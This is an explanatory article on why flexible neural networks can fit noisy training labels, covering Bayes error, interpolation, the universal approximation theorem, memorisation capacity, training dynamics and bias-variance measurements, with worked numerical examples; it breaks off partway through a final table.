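# Overfitting in neural networks: why flexible models fit noise, and how regularisation, early stopping and data augmentation respond

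## Learning from noisy examples

An overfitted model matches its training examples so closely, including their noise, that it predicts new cases worse than a looser fit would. Statisticians knew the problem from curve fitting and regression long before neural networks became common, and they usually advised keeping the model small relative to the data. People who build modern neural networks mostly disregard that advice. Their networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples and can match noisy training data almost perfectly, yet still predict well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, count this among the field's major surprises for statistical theory.

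### Examples, models and training

Supervised learning starts from a list of examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y. The input might be the floor area of a flat and the label its selling price, or the input might be the pixels of a photograph and the label the word "cat". The aim is a rule that takes a new x and returns a good guess at y. Some assumption has to connect the old examples with the new ones, and the usual one is that all of them come independently from a single unchanging source. When the label is a number, the standard description is

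y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the average label for inputs like x, and ε is noise: a random amount that averages zero and has variance (average squared size) σ². Noise in this sense is whatever part of the label the input cannot predict, and it need not be anyone's mistake. Two flats of 60 square metres sell for different prices because one has a better view. As long as x records only the area, the view counts as noise; record the view as well and some of the noise turns into signal. Label noise is a narrower term for training labels that are wrong or random, whether because an annotator slipped or because an experimenter scrambled them on purpose.

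A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The straight line w₀ + w₁x has two, and a polynomial of degree nine, w₀ + w₁x + … + w₉x⁹, has ten. A neural network has anything from a handful to many billions. Each of its units multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed nonlinear function. The most popular choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Units are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Plotted against a single input, the output of one ReLU unit is flat on one side of a single kink and sloped on the other. Adding up many such units gives a bent line with as many kinks as needed. This is the intuition behind the universal approximation theorem, by which a wide enough network can come arbitrarily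 close to any continuous function on a bounded region.

Training means choosing the weights, and for that one needs a score. The loss measures how bad a single prediction is. For numbers it is commonly the squared difference between prediction and label; for categories it is commonly the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category. The average loss over the training examples is the training error (for categories, people also use the plain share of wrong answers). Gradient descent lowers it by small steps: compute the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then move each weight a little way downhill,

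new weights = old weights − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Computing the slope over all the data at every step is expensive, so in practice each step uses a small random batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch is 500 steps, and training usually runs for many epochs.

A low training error is weak evidence that a model will do well on new examples, because training minimises that error directly. Practitioners therefore divide their data into three sets. The training set is used to fit the weights. The validation set, which gradient descent never uses, guides choices such as the degree of a polynomial or when to stop training. The test set is used only at the end, to measure the test error, which is the error on fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test error minus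 the training error. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the test error only estimates the average error over the whole source, and that treating the two as identical can hide an unlucky test set, one that people have consulted too often, or a change in the source.

### The floor under every prediction

Suppose a trained model predicts ŷ for some input, and a fresh label y = f(x) + ε then arrives. The squared miss is

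(y − ŷ)² = (f(x) − ŷ)² + 2ε(f(x) − ŷ) + ε²

The fresh noise ε has nothing to do with ŷ, which came out of earlier data, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to σ². What remains is

average test error = (f(x) − ŷ)² + σ²

No model can have a test error below σ², the Bayes error, and a model reaches this minimum only by predicting f(x) itself. The rest of the test error, here (f(x) − ŷ)², is the excess error, the only part that better modelling can reduce. The excess error splits further into bias and variance when we consider how ŷ would change with a different training set. Classification also has a minimum error. If the source flips each of two possible labels with probability q, below one half, even the best possible classifier is wrong at rate q.

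The same algebra shows why training error underestimates the error on new examples. On a training example, the noise and the prediction are correlated because the weights have adjusted to ε. In the extreme case, the model reproduces the label exactly, ŷ = f(x) + ε. The middle term is then −2ε², which cancels the other two, so the training error is zero, below the floor that noise sets for the expected error on new examples. A model that reproduces every training label exactly, noise included, interpolates the data.

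### Ten points on a line

Suppose the true relation is y = x, and we observe it at ten inputs, x = 0, 1, 2, up to 9, with noise of standard deviation 1 added to each output. A least-squares line, which minimises the sum of squared errors, runs through the middle of the points and touches few of them. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, and ten points give ten equations, so exactly one such polynomial passes through every point. This curve stays fairly close to the true line in the middle of the range, but it swings far above or below the line between the last two points at each end, and moves even further away just beyond the last point.

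The polynomial swings widely because each prediction is a weighted sum of the ten labels, and some of the weights are large. The weights depend only on the positions of the inputs. In the prediction at x = 0.5, the label at x = 4 has a weight of −3.34. If that label is too high by 1, the curve drops by 3.34 at x = 0.5, even if the labels nearby are correct. The same error moves the fitted line by only 0.12 at that point. With noise on all ten labels, the polynomial typically misses the diagonal by 6.1 at x = 0.5, by 0.88 at the centre and by about 430 at x = 10, one step outside the data. The line typically misses by 0.54, 0.32 and 0.68 at the same points.

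The mean squared errors below are averaged over many redraws of the noise. The test inputs are the nine points halfway between neighbouring dots, and the Bayes error is 1.

| | Straight line | Degree-nine polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.80 | 0 |
| Test error | 1.18 | 10.7 |
| Excess error | 0.18 | 9.7 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.38 | 10.7 |

The polynomial fits the training data better than the line does, but its test error is nine times as high. This is overfitting: fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions on fresh data worse than a less exact fit would. The opposite fault is underfitting. A model that predicts 4.5 for every input underfits because it ignores the slope, and its excess error at the ten original inputs is 8.25.

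Test error also depends on where the test inputs lie. If the fresh labels come at the same ten inputs instead of between them, the polynomial's expected squared error is 2, because its prediction carries the old noise and the label carries new noise, each with variance 1. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, shows that every interpolating model has an error of 2σ² at the training inputs, twice the lowest achievable error. Between those inputs, the error depends on how the particular model interpolates, and the polynomial does so badly.

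Bishop (2006), in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, gives a well-known version of this picture with ten slightly noisy points from a sine wave. The degree-nine polynomial again passes through every point and oscillates wildly. Its largest coefficient exceeds a million in magnitude, a sign that large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. When the same polynomial is fitted to 100 points, it has far too few coefficients to pass through them all, and most of the oscillation disappears.

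### A large gap is not the same as overfitting

In the table, the model with the larger gap is also the worse one, and it is tempting to read the gap as a gauge of overfitting. For models that interpolate noisy data this goes wrong, and a short argument from Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, shows why. If the training error is zero, then

gap = test error − 0 = test error ≥ Bayes error

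If a model fits noisy training data with zero error, the gap between its training and test error is at least as large as the noise floor, however good its predictions and however much data there is. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) point out in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that any guarantee about the gap for such a model must therefore be a guarantee about its entire error.

Suppose we add a needle-thin spike to the fitted straight line at each of the ten training inputs, just tall or deep enough to reach the label. The new model interpolates, so its training error is zero and its gap grows from 0.38 to 1.18. A fresh input almost never lands on a spike, so the model's test error is still 1.18, the same as the line's. The model has fitted all the noise without increasing its test error, so by the definition above it has not overfitted. By contrast, the model that always answers 4.5 predicts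 terribly, even though its average gap is zero when it is tested with fresh labels at the same ten inputs.

Some methods in ordinary use can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. One is kernel regression, which predicts by a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) reports a kernel method that interpolates its training data, corrupted labels included, yet has a test error very close to the Bayes error, the lowest any classifier can achieve, even with 80 per cent of the data corrupted. The gap between training and test error can still be large. If there are ten classes and each corrupted label is drawn at random from them, even the best possible classifier disagrees with 72 per cent of the equally corrupted test labels. An interpolating classifier that matched it would have a gap of 72 percentage points and no excess error.

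The nearest-neighbour rule falls between that case and the polynomial. It copies the label of the closest training example, so it interpolates the training data. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) cites the classical result that with unlimited data the rule's error is at most twice the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. For example, suppose there are two classes and labels flip at rate q. The copied label and a fresh one disagree when exactly one of them has flipped, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.1 that is 18 per cent, compared with a Bayes error of 10 per cent, so fitting the noise increases the error but less than doubles it.

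All of these comparisons need the Bayes error, which is unknown for most real data. A practitioner can still detect overfitting by comparing the test errors of a closer and a looser fit to the training data. Researchers who need a known Bayes error often create one by scrambling a known share of the labels, which is why so many experiments on overfitting use deliberate label noise.

Researchers use "overfitting" in different senses, which causes confusion. Bartlett and colleagues use it for a fit that is closer than it should be, whether or not predictions suffer, hence their phrase "benign overfitting". *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* likewise counts every interpolating predictor as overfitted by definition, and the lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) define overfitting as fitting the noise. Curth objects that in ordinary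 statistical usage the word already implies bad predictions, which makes benign overfitting impossible by definition, and prefers "benign interpolation", a term that Sterkenburg and colleagues adopt. The sense used here is close to that of Neal (2019) in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, where a model overfits if its true error is higher than that of some less exact fit. In this sense, a model can fit the noise without overfitting.

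Flexibility alone may not explain what happened when the polynomial was fitted to the ten dots. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fits a polynomial of degree 150 and adds to the loss a penalty that grows steeply with the power of x, so that a weight on x⁵⁰ is penalised far more than the same weight on x². When the data lie on a straight line, the fit is that line, with the higher terms at zero. When the data are pure noise, the same model with the same penalty goes through every point. The penalty leaves the model able to fit noise but changes which of the many available fits training selects.

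Two separate questions remain. The first is why flexible models fit noise at all, when the noise doesn't help them predict the next example. The second is why fitting every random error does little harm to some models, which still predict nearly as well as possible, while others fail as badly as the degree-nine polynomial. This second question includes how far penalties on the weights, early stopping or extra data can improve the models that fail.

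## Why a universal approximator can fit noise

The degree-nine polynomial could pass through ten noisy points because it had ten adjustable coefficients. A neural network can do the same for any number of points if it is wide enough. Much of the reason is in a 1989 theorem about the functions that networks can represent, although mathematicians proved it with noise-free functions in mind.

### The universal approximation theorem

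Take a network with d inputs and a single layer of m units. Its output is

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

where σ is the fixed nonlinear function, wⱼ·x is unit j's weighted sum of the inputs, bⱼ is the constant added to it, and aⱼ is the weight on the unit's output. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered any continuous σ that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right, a shape known as sigmoidal. He proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube, where each input lies between 0 and 1, and for every tolerance ε > 0, there are a number m and a set of weights such that

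|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

The target f and the tolerance are fixed first, and the width m can then be as large as needed, with weights of any size. The universal approximator is therefore the family of networks of all widths, not any single network. Funahashi, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, reached the same conclusion in 1989 for increasing sigmoidal functions. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) note in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* that these nearly simultaneous proofs used very different techniques.

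ReLU is not sigmoidal because it grows without limit, but the difference max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) is sigmoidal. It is 0 until z = 0, rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. Two ReLU units can therefore replace one sigmoidal unit, so the theorem also holds for ReLU networks.

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) showed that essentially any σ works unless it is a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units doesn't raise the maximum degree of the output. If σ is a parabola, for example, the degree never exceeds two. Now suppose σ is smooth but not a polynomial, and the network has a single input x. The expression [σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h is itself a network of two units, and as h shrinks it approaches x·σ′(wx + b), which at w = 0 is a constant times x. Further differences give x²,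 x³ and so on, so networks can come arbitrarily close to any polynomial. Weierstrass had shown in the nineteenth century that polynomials of unrestricted degree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, so networks can too. The constants b are essential. Without them, units of the form sin(wx) produce only functions that are antisymmetric around zero, and no sum of them comes close to a cosine.

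The theorem gives no useful estimate of how many hidden units a network needs. In one dimension, if the slope of f never exceeds C, a staircase of C/ε step-shaped units can approximate f to within ε. A slope of 5 and a tolerance of 0.1 therefore require 50 units. Extending this construction to d dimensions means dividing the cube into cells of side δ, which takes on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ units. With δ = 0.1 and ten inputs, that is ten billion units. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

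Barron found a large exception in 1993. For functions with a finite value of a quantity B, which adds up the frequencies in f weighted by their strength, Mukherjee and Talukdar give his bound as

mean squared error ≤ 4r²B² / m

on a ball of radius r. The dimension no longer appears in the exponent. B is never smaller than the steepest slope of f, though, and noise makes functions steep. Suppose two inputs 0.01 apart carry the labels 1 and −1. Any smooth curve through both has a slope of at least 200 somewhere, so with r = 1 the bound is no better than 160,000/m, and it takes 16 million units to guarantee a mean squared error of 0.01. This is only an upper bound, and far fewer units may do the job. Still, it suggests that noise costs more units than a smooth signal.

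Two further gaps matter more for overfitting. Cybenko and Leshno et al. proved that good weights exist, but neither paper explains how training might find them. The theorem also compares the network with a known function at every point of the cube, while a training set provides noisy labels at only n points.

### Random labels lie on a continuous function too

Let x₁, …, xₙ be distinct inputs with any labels at all, perhaps the results of coin flips. Write r for half the smallest distance between two of the inputs, and define

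g(x) = y₁·max(0, 1 − ‖x − x₁‖/r) + … + yₙ·max(0, 1 − ‖x − xₙ‖/r)

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance from x to xᵢ. Each term is a tent: it has height yᵢ at its own input and falls to zero before it reaches any other. So g is continuous and takes exactly the value yᵢ at xᵢ. By the universal approximation theorem some network stays within ε of g everywhere, and therefore within ε of every training label. Its mean squared training error is below ε². If the labels are 1 and −1 and the sign of the output decides the category, any tolerance below 1 already gives a training error of zero.

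This argument holds wherever the labels came from, so the height of a tent can be a measured price or a random number. It requires only that the inputs differ, because a function cannot return two values for the same x. If two flats are recorded only as "60 square metres" and sold at different prices, no model can fit both prices exactly. Two photographs are almost never identical, so this rarely prevents a perfect fit to image data.

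g is nearly useless as a predictor because it returns zero at any input that isn't close to a training example. But infinitely many other continuous functions pass through the same training points, including some excellent predictors, and the theorem applies equally to all of them.

### Fitting n labels with 2n + d weights

The tents prove that a fit exists but don't give a sensible size for the network. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), published at a conference in 2017 and known mainly for its experiments, proves a much sharper result for finite samples. A ReLU network with one layer of units and 2n + d weights can reproduce any n labels on any n distinct inputs with d components. The proof is short and has three steps.

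We first project every input onto a line by choosing a direction a, which takes d weights, and replacing each input x with the number a·x. Two distinct inputs have the same projection only if a is perpendicular to their difference. There are finitely many pairs, so a direction picked at random separates all the inputs. We then number the inputs in order of their projections, so that p₁ < p₂ < … < pₙ.

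The network has n units that all use this projection. Unit j has its kink at bⱼ, just before the j-th point, so that b₁ < p₁ < b₂ < p₂ < … < bₙ < pₙ. These kink positions add n more weights. Unit j outputs max(0, a·x − bⱼ), which is zero for every training point before the j-th and positive from the j-th onwards.

The last n weights are the output weights v₁, …, vₙ. The first point activates only unit 1, so its label determines v₁. The second activates units 1 and 2, and since v₁ is already known, its label determines v₂. Each later label determines one more weight in the same way. The matrix of this system has zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers pᵢ − bᵢ on it, so the system always has exactly one solution.

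Here is a small case. The projections are 1, 2 and 3, the kinks are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, −1 and 1. The equations are

0.5v₁ = 1
1.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ = −1
2.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + 0.5v₃ = 1

The first equation gives v₁ = 2. The second becomes 3 + 0.5v₂ = −1, so v₂ = −8. The third becomes 5 − 12 + 0.5v₃ = 1, so v₃ = 16. With these weights, the network fits all three labels exactly. At projection 4 it predicts 3.5 × 2 − 2.5 × 8 + 1.5 × 16 = 11, although the largest label it was fitted to is 1. If all three labels were 1, the output weights would be only 2, −4 and 4.

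The alternating labels need larger weights because the line has to turn more sharply, but the construction predicts badly even when the labels agree. A different ReLU network, with one kink at the middle point and a constant added to the output, connects the data points with straight lines and extends the last line. Both networks fit all three labels, and the table compares their predictions between the data points and beyond them.

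| Projection | Kinks before the points, labels 1, −1, 1 | Joined dots, labels 1, −1, 1 | Kinks before the points, labels 1, 1, 1 | Joined dots, labels 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first construction gets worse as the number of points grows. When the points are one unit apart and each kink sits halfway between neighbours, the height h of the line at successive kinks follows the rule hᵢ₊₁ = 2yᵢ − hᵢ, so an early error never dies away. With 100 labels of pure noise with standard deviation 1, the prediction half a step past the last point is typically off by 20. Joining the same points with straight lines instead gives a typical error of 0.7 halfway between neighbours.

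CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images, and the 2016 paper's experiments cropped them to 2,352 numbers each. The theorem's construction then needs 102,352 weights, while the networks in those experiments had between 1.2 and 1.7 million. Networks of that size could therefore represent a perfect fit to arbitrary labels. The construction is very wide, with one unit per image, but the paper also gives a deeper version with k layers of roughly n/k units each, which still has a number of weights proportional to n + d. Each layer fits the points in one stretch of the line, and a small selector picks the layer that handles the incoming x.

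### How few weights are enough

A network memorises a dataset when it reproduces every training label. Its memorisation capacity is the largest n such that, for any n inputs and labels, some choice of weights memorises them. Baum showed in 1988 that n/d threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, can split n points in d dimensions into any two groups, if the points are in general position. Each unit has d incoming weights, so they have about n weights in total.

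A network needs about n weights to fit n arbitrary real-valued labels, but far fewer if the labels come from a fixed list of categories. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that roughly √n weights are then enough, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the inputs stay some minimum distance apart. The paper's network is only 12 units wide and about √n layers deep, and it works as a lookup table. It projects the inputs to a line, as before, and scales them so that each has its own whole-number part. It then cuts the line into about √n blocks. For each block, one enormous weight stores the positions of all the points as consecutive binary digits, and another stores their labels. The remaining layers read the digits a few at a time, compare the stored positions with the incoming one, and output the matching label.

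Memorising n examples with only about √n weights requires about √n bits per weight. Vardi and colleagues show that this precision is unavoidable: a network with n^(1−c) weights, for c up to one half, needs about nᶜ bits in each. Counting the possible labellings also shows why precision matters. Ten-way labels for 50,000 images amount to about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that stores 32 bits per weight needs at least about 5,200 weights to be able to hold every possible labelling. That is far fewer than 50,000 but far more than √50,000, which is about 224.

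Yang and Yang (2026) show in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* that, under ordinary conditions on the spacing of the inputs, a network of width W and depth L can memorise n points when W²L² is about n. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. Such a network has about W²L weights, so a deeper, narrower network can memorise the same number of points with fewer weights. Ignoring constants, a million points need either width 100 and depth 10, with about 100,000 weights, or width 10 and depth 100, with about 10,000.

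The condition on spacing is necessary. Sontag proved in 1997 that a network that must handle any n distinct inputs, however close together, needs a number of weights proportional to n. Yang and Yang cite a 2026 result by Siegel that the same holds, even with two categories, once the inputs may be exponentially close. Different digital images are never nearly that close, because when pixel values are stored in 256 levels and scaled to run from 0 to 1, two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel.

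The bounds show that a network with fewer weights than examples can still fit noise exactly. These constructions don't describe networks that anyone trains, however. No standard training method would arrive at Vardi and colleagues' weights, and rounding them to 32 bits would destroy the fit.

### Why gradient descent reaches the fit

That suitable weights exist is one thing, and that training finds them is another. For a linear model the second part is easy. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* considers predictions w·x with at least as many inputs as examples. Gradient descent that starts from w = 0 changes w only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the final weights are a combination α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ. Asking for a perfect fit then gives the equation

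Kα = y

where K is the n × n table of products xᵢ·xⱼ between training inputs, called the kernel matrix. If the inputs are linearly independent, this has exactly one solution for any labels y, random ones included.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that a very wide neural network behaves during training almost like such a linear model. Write rᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ for the error on example i, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Let gᵢ be the list of slopes of the prediction ŷᵢ with respect to every weight in the network. When gradient descent takes small steps, the errors change at the rate

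dr/dt = −Kr, with Kᵢⱼ = gᵢ·gⱼ

For any errors r, the quantity r·Kr equals the squared length of r₁g₁ + … + rₙgₙ. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the n lists of slopes cancel one another in some combination. If they never do, K is positive definite. Let λ > 0 be its smallest eigenvalue, which is the least value of r·Kr among all error vectors of length one. Then the sum of squared errors shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ, and

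sum of squared errors at time t ≤ e^(−2λt) × sum of squared errors at the start

The training error goes to zero even when the labels are noisy. The labels affect training only through the initial errors, so noise can slow the decay but not stop it.

In the three-point example, if the projection and the kinks are held fixed and only the output weights are trained, the eigenvalues of K are 11.3, 0.20 and 0.007. Gradient descent is stable only with a learning rate below about 0.18, and at 0.17 the slowest part of the error takes some 3,900 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its initial size. The weights still end at 2, −8 and 16, because no other values fit the labels. Early stopping depends on which parts of the labels the network fits early and which it fits late.

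This argument assumed that K stays positive definite while the weights move, which holds if the network is wide enough. In a network with m units whose combined output is scaled by 1/√m, the units share any change in the prediction, so each weight has to move by only about 1/√m. With 10,000 units that is 0.01, against starting values of around 1. The slopes gᵢ therefore barely change, so K barely changes either. Du and colleagues proved this in 2019 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their proof requires squared loss and inputs no two of which point in the same direction, and it covers training only the weights going into the hidden units.

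The width in that proof grows as the sixth power of n. For 50,000 examples this is more than 10²⁸ units, so the theorem does not directly apply to networks that people can build. In networks of ordinary width, the weights move far enough to change K, so a bound based on K at the start of training no longer applies. That change also accounts for much of these networks' usefulness. The guarantee fails when the network has fewer weights than examples, because n lists of slopes with fewer than n entries each must cancel in some combination. It also fails when two identical inputs have different labels. A penalty on the weights leaves some training error. With cross-entropy, the loss has no minimum at finite weights once every example is classified correctly, so the weights keep growing and the equation above no longer describes them.

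Ordinary neural networks can fit random labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), the reissue of a 2016 paper, uses the term "effective capacity" for the set of functions that a training procedure reaches, rather than all those the network could represent. Its random-label experiments measure this capacity directly and show that it is large enough to fit the whole training set. The wide-network argument makes that result less surprising, but for networks of realistic size it is still mostly an empirical observation.

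### Other universal models, and some that are not

Like neural networks, polynomials are universal approximators if their degree can grow. So are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs, the most common form of kernel regression. For distinct inputs, the Gaussian kernel matrix K is positive definite whatever the width of the bumps, so Kα = y has a solution α for every set of labels y. If the bumps are much narrower than the spacing of the data, the fit returns to zero between points, much like the tents above. Wider bumps give a smooth curve through the same points.

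A model does not have to be universal to fit noise. A linear model in d dimensions can approximate only linear functions, yet when d is at least n it can fit any labels on n linearly independent inputs. Even a model with a single weight can fit arbitrary labels on some inputs. Suppose the model predicts the sign of sin(ωx), and the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have labels 1, −1 and 1. Setting ω = 101π fits all three, because the digits of 101 encode the labels, with 0 for positive and 1 for negative. The tens digit gives the label at 0.1, the hundreds digit the label at 0.01, and the thousands digit, which is 0, the label at 0.001. However many inputs are added in this sequence, a single ω can encode their labels, much as the long weights do in Vardi and colleagues' network. The model therefore has infinite VC dimension, the standard measure of flexibility, which is the size of the largest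 set of points that a model can label in every possible way. Yet no ω fits the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with labels 1, 1, −1 and 1, so the model's memorisation capacity in the stricter sense, which requires fitting any labels on any inputs, is less than four.

So we can't predict from universality or the number of weights how much harm a perfect fit will do. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that many classifiers can fit the same data perfectly but behave differently on new cases. The harm depends on which one training returns. In the 2016 paper, a Gaussian kernel fitted exactly to the CIFAR-10 training labels got 46 per cent of the test images wrong when its inputs were raw pixels. When the images first went through a layer of random, untrained filters, the exact fit got 17 per cent wrong.

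## Bias and variance in very flexible models

Fits that match the training data equally well can predict very differently, as the two Gaussian-kernel fits to CIFAR-10 did. One way to study this is to ask how much a model's predictions would change if we collected the training data again. A model that follows the noise would predict something different each time, because the noise would be different. A model too rigid to follow the true relation would make roughly the same mistake each time. The variance measures the scatter in the predictions, and the bias measures the repeated mistake.

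### Splitting the excess error

At a given input x, one trained model has the excess error (f(x) − ŷ)². Now imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the source and training the same kind of model on each. The prediction ŷ varies from one training set to the next. Let A be its average. Then f(x) − ŷ = (f(x) − A) + (A − ŷ), and squaring gives

(f(x) − ŷ)² = (f(x) − A)² + 2(f(x) − A)(A − ŷ) + (A − ŷ)²

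The difference f(x) − A is the same for every training set, and A − ŷ averages to zero by the definition of A, so the middle term disappears on average. Adding the noise in the fresh label, we get

expected squared error = (f(x) − A)² + average of (ŷ − A)² + σ²

The three terms are the squared bias, the variance and the noise.

In the ten-point example, the straight line and the degree-nine polynomial can both represent the true relation y = x, and least squares recovers it on average. Their squared bias is therefore zero, and their excess errors of 0.18 and 9.7 are entirely variance. The model that always predicts 4.5 has no variance, so its excess error of 8.25 is entirely squared bias.

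The split between bias and variance depends on whether we redraw only the noise in the training data or the inputs as well. The total error is the same on average, but redrawing the inputs moves part of the bias into the variance. In neural networks, the random initial weights and the order of the batches add further variance. This form of the split is for squared error. Cross-entropy has a similar one, in which the average prediction comes from averaging the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, but the error rate has no equally clean version.

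Nothing in the algebra makes one term rise when the other falls. That has to come from the model.

### The trade-off in nearest-neighbour averaging

A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to x. Suppose we keep the inputs and redraw only the noise. An average of k independent noise terms, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k, so

variance = σ²/k
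bias = f(x) − average of f over the k neighbours

Increasing k reduces the variance but brings in neighbours from further away, where f may be quite different. Suppose the true curve is x²/10, there is one training example at every whole number, and the noise variance is 1. For odd k, the average of the curve over the k points nearest a whole-number input is higher than the curve's value at that input by (k² − 1)/120.

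| k | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

The excess error is U-shaped in k, with its minimum at k = 5. With four times as much noise, the variances would be four times as large and the best choice in the table would be k = 7.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, observed the same shift in an experiment. They drew 100 points in a rectangle and labelled each by whether it lay above or below a sine wave. With exact labels, averaging two or three neighbours worked best. When they blurred the boundary by labelling each point according to a randomly displaced copy of it, the best number rose to eight or nine.

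### What happened when people measured networks

Geman and colleagues expected that adding hidden units to a neural network would reduce bias and increase variance, the opposite of increasing k in k-nearest neighbours. Their paper made this the standard view, and people still quoted its phrase "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance" decades later. They concluded that learning hard tasks is essentially impossible unless people first build suitable biases into the machine.

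The evidence was weaker for networks than for nearest neighbours. On the blurred sine wave, a network with one hidden unit did best and one with 15 did worst, as expected. The other test used 1,200 handwritten digits, each a 16 by 16 grid of black or white pixels with a fifth of them flipped at random. For each network size, Geman and colleagues trained about 50 networks on different sets of 200 digits and stopped training at the step with the lowest total error. Bias fell as the networks grew, as expected, but variance dipped in the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. They attributed the dip to convergence problems and perhaps to early stopping, and kept their conclusion.

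In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal re-examined these plots and pointed out that the variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the digit graph. The fall began at about the size where the networks first had more weights than target numbers to fit. Each training set contained 200 digits with ten target numbers each, or 2,000 in total, while a network with eight hidden units has 2,146 weights and one with 24 has 6,418. This may be a coincidence, since early stopping kept the networks from fitting all the targets, but later experiments found the same pattern.

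Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with networks of one hidden layer. They used MNIST's handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 and a noisy sine curve. For each width, they resampled the training set 50 times with replacement and trained a network on each version without a weight penalty, dropout or data augmentation, usually continuing long after it reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Both bias and variance fell as the networks became wider, even with only 100 training digits. On the sine curve, 100 networks of width 10,000 learned nearly the same function, while networks of width 15 varied widely.

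They also divided the variance into two sources:

variance = average over training sets of (scatter between initialisations) + scatter between training sets of (average over initialisations)

Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width to estimate how much variance came from initialisation and how much from the choice of training set. As the networks grew wider, the variance from initialisation shrank, while the variance from the training set rose slowly and then levelled off, so the total fell. They found the same trend when they used the full training set for each update instead of small batches, so random batches are unlikely to be the cause.

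This result has limits. The resampled training sets all came from one dataset and overlapped heavily, so they only approximate fresh draws from the source. With 100 digits, Neal and colleagues had to tune the learning rate separately for each width, because bias didn't fall steadily when all widths shared one rate. Variance also changed differently with depth than with width.

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves of 25,000 and trained a copy of ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, on each. Half the squared distance between the two copies' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance. They averaged this estimate over three random splits, and did this for network widths from an eighth to four times the standard.

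The bias fell steadily with width, while the variance rose to a peak and then fell. This pattern reconciles the earlier results. Neal and colleagues mostly saw the variance fall, although Neal's thesis mentions an early hump in some plots, and Geman and colleagues saw it rise and begin to fall. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures, on MNIST and other image sets, and with cross-entropy. Increasing depth again had a different effect, lowering the bias but slightly raising the variance.

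The same paper gives a simple case in which the variance peak can be worked out exactly. A network receives d inputs, and p hidden units each compute a random, untrained combination of them. Only the output weights are trained, on unlimited noise-free data from a linear rule. With the signal scaled to 1, a vanishing penalty and q = p/d no greater than 1,

squared bias = (1 − q)²
variance = q(1 − q)
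excess error = 1 − q

The networks' predictions do not vary when there are no hidden units, because every network predicts zero, or when there are d units, because every network recovers the rule exactly. In between, each network uses a different random part of the inputs, and the predictions vary most at q = ½. The test error falls linearly as hidden units are added, up to d. Because the training data are unlimited, neither noise nor fitting the data exactly causes the hump in variation.

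### How two curves make three shapes

If bias falls while variance rises and then falls, the test-error curve can take quite different shapes, depending on the relative size of the two. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns use the same bias but multiply the variance by 6 and by 12.

| Width | Squared bias | Variance | Sum | Sum, variance × 6 | Sum, variance × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
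| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 13 | 16 |
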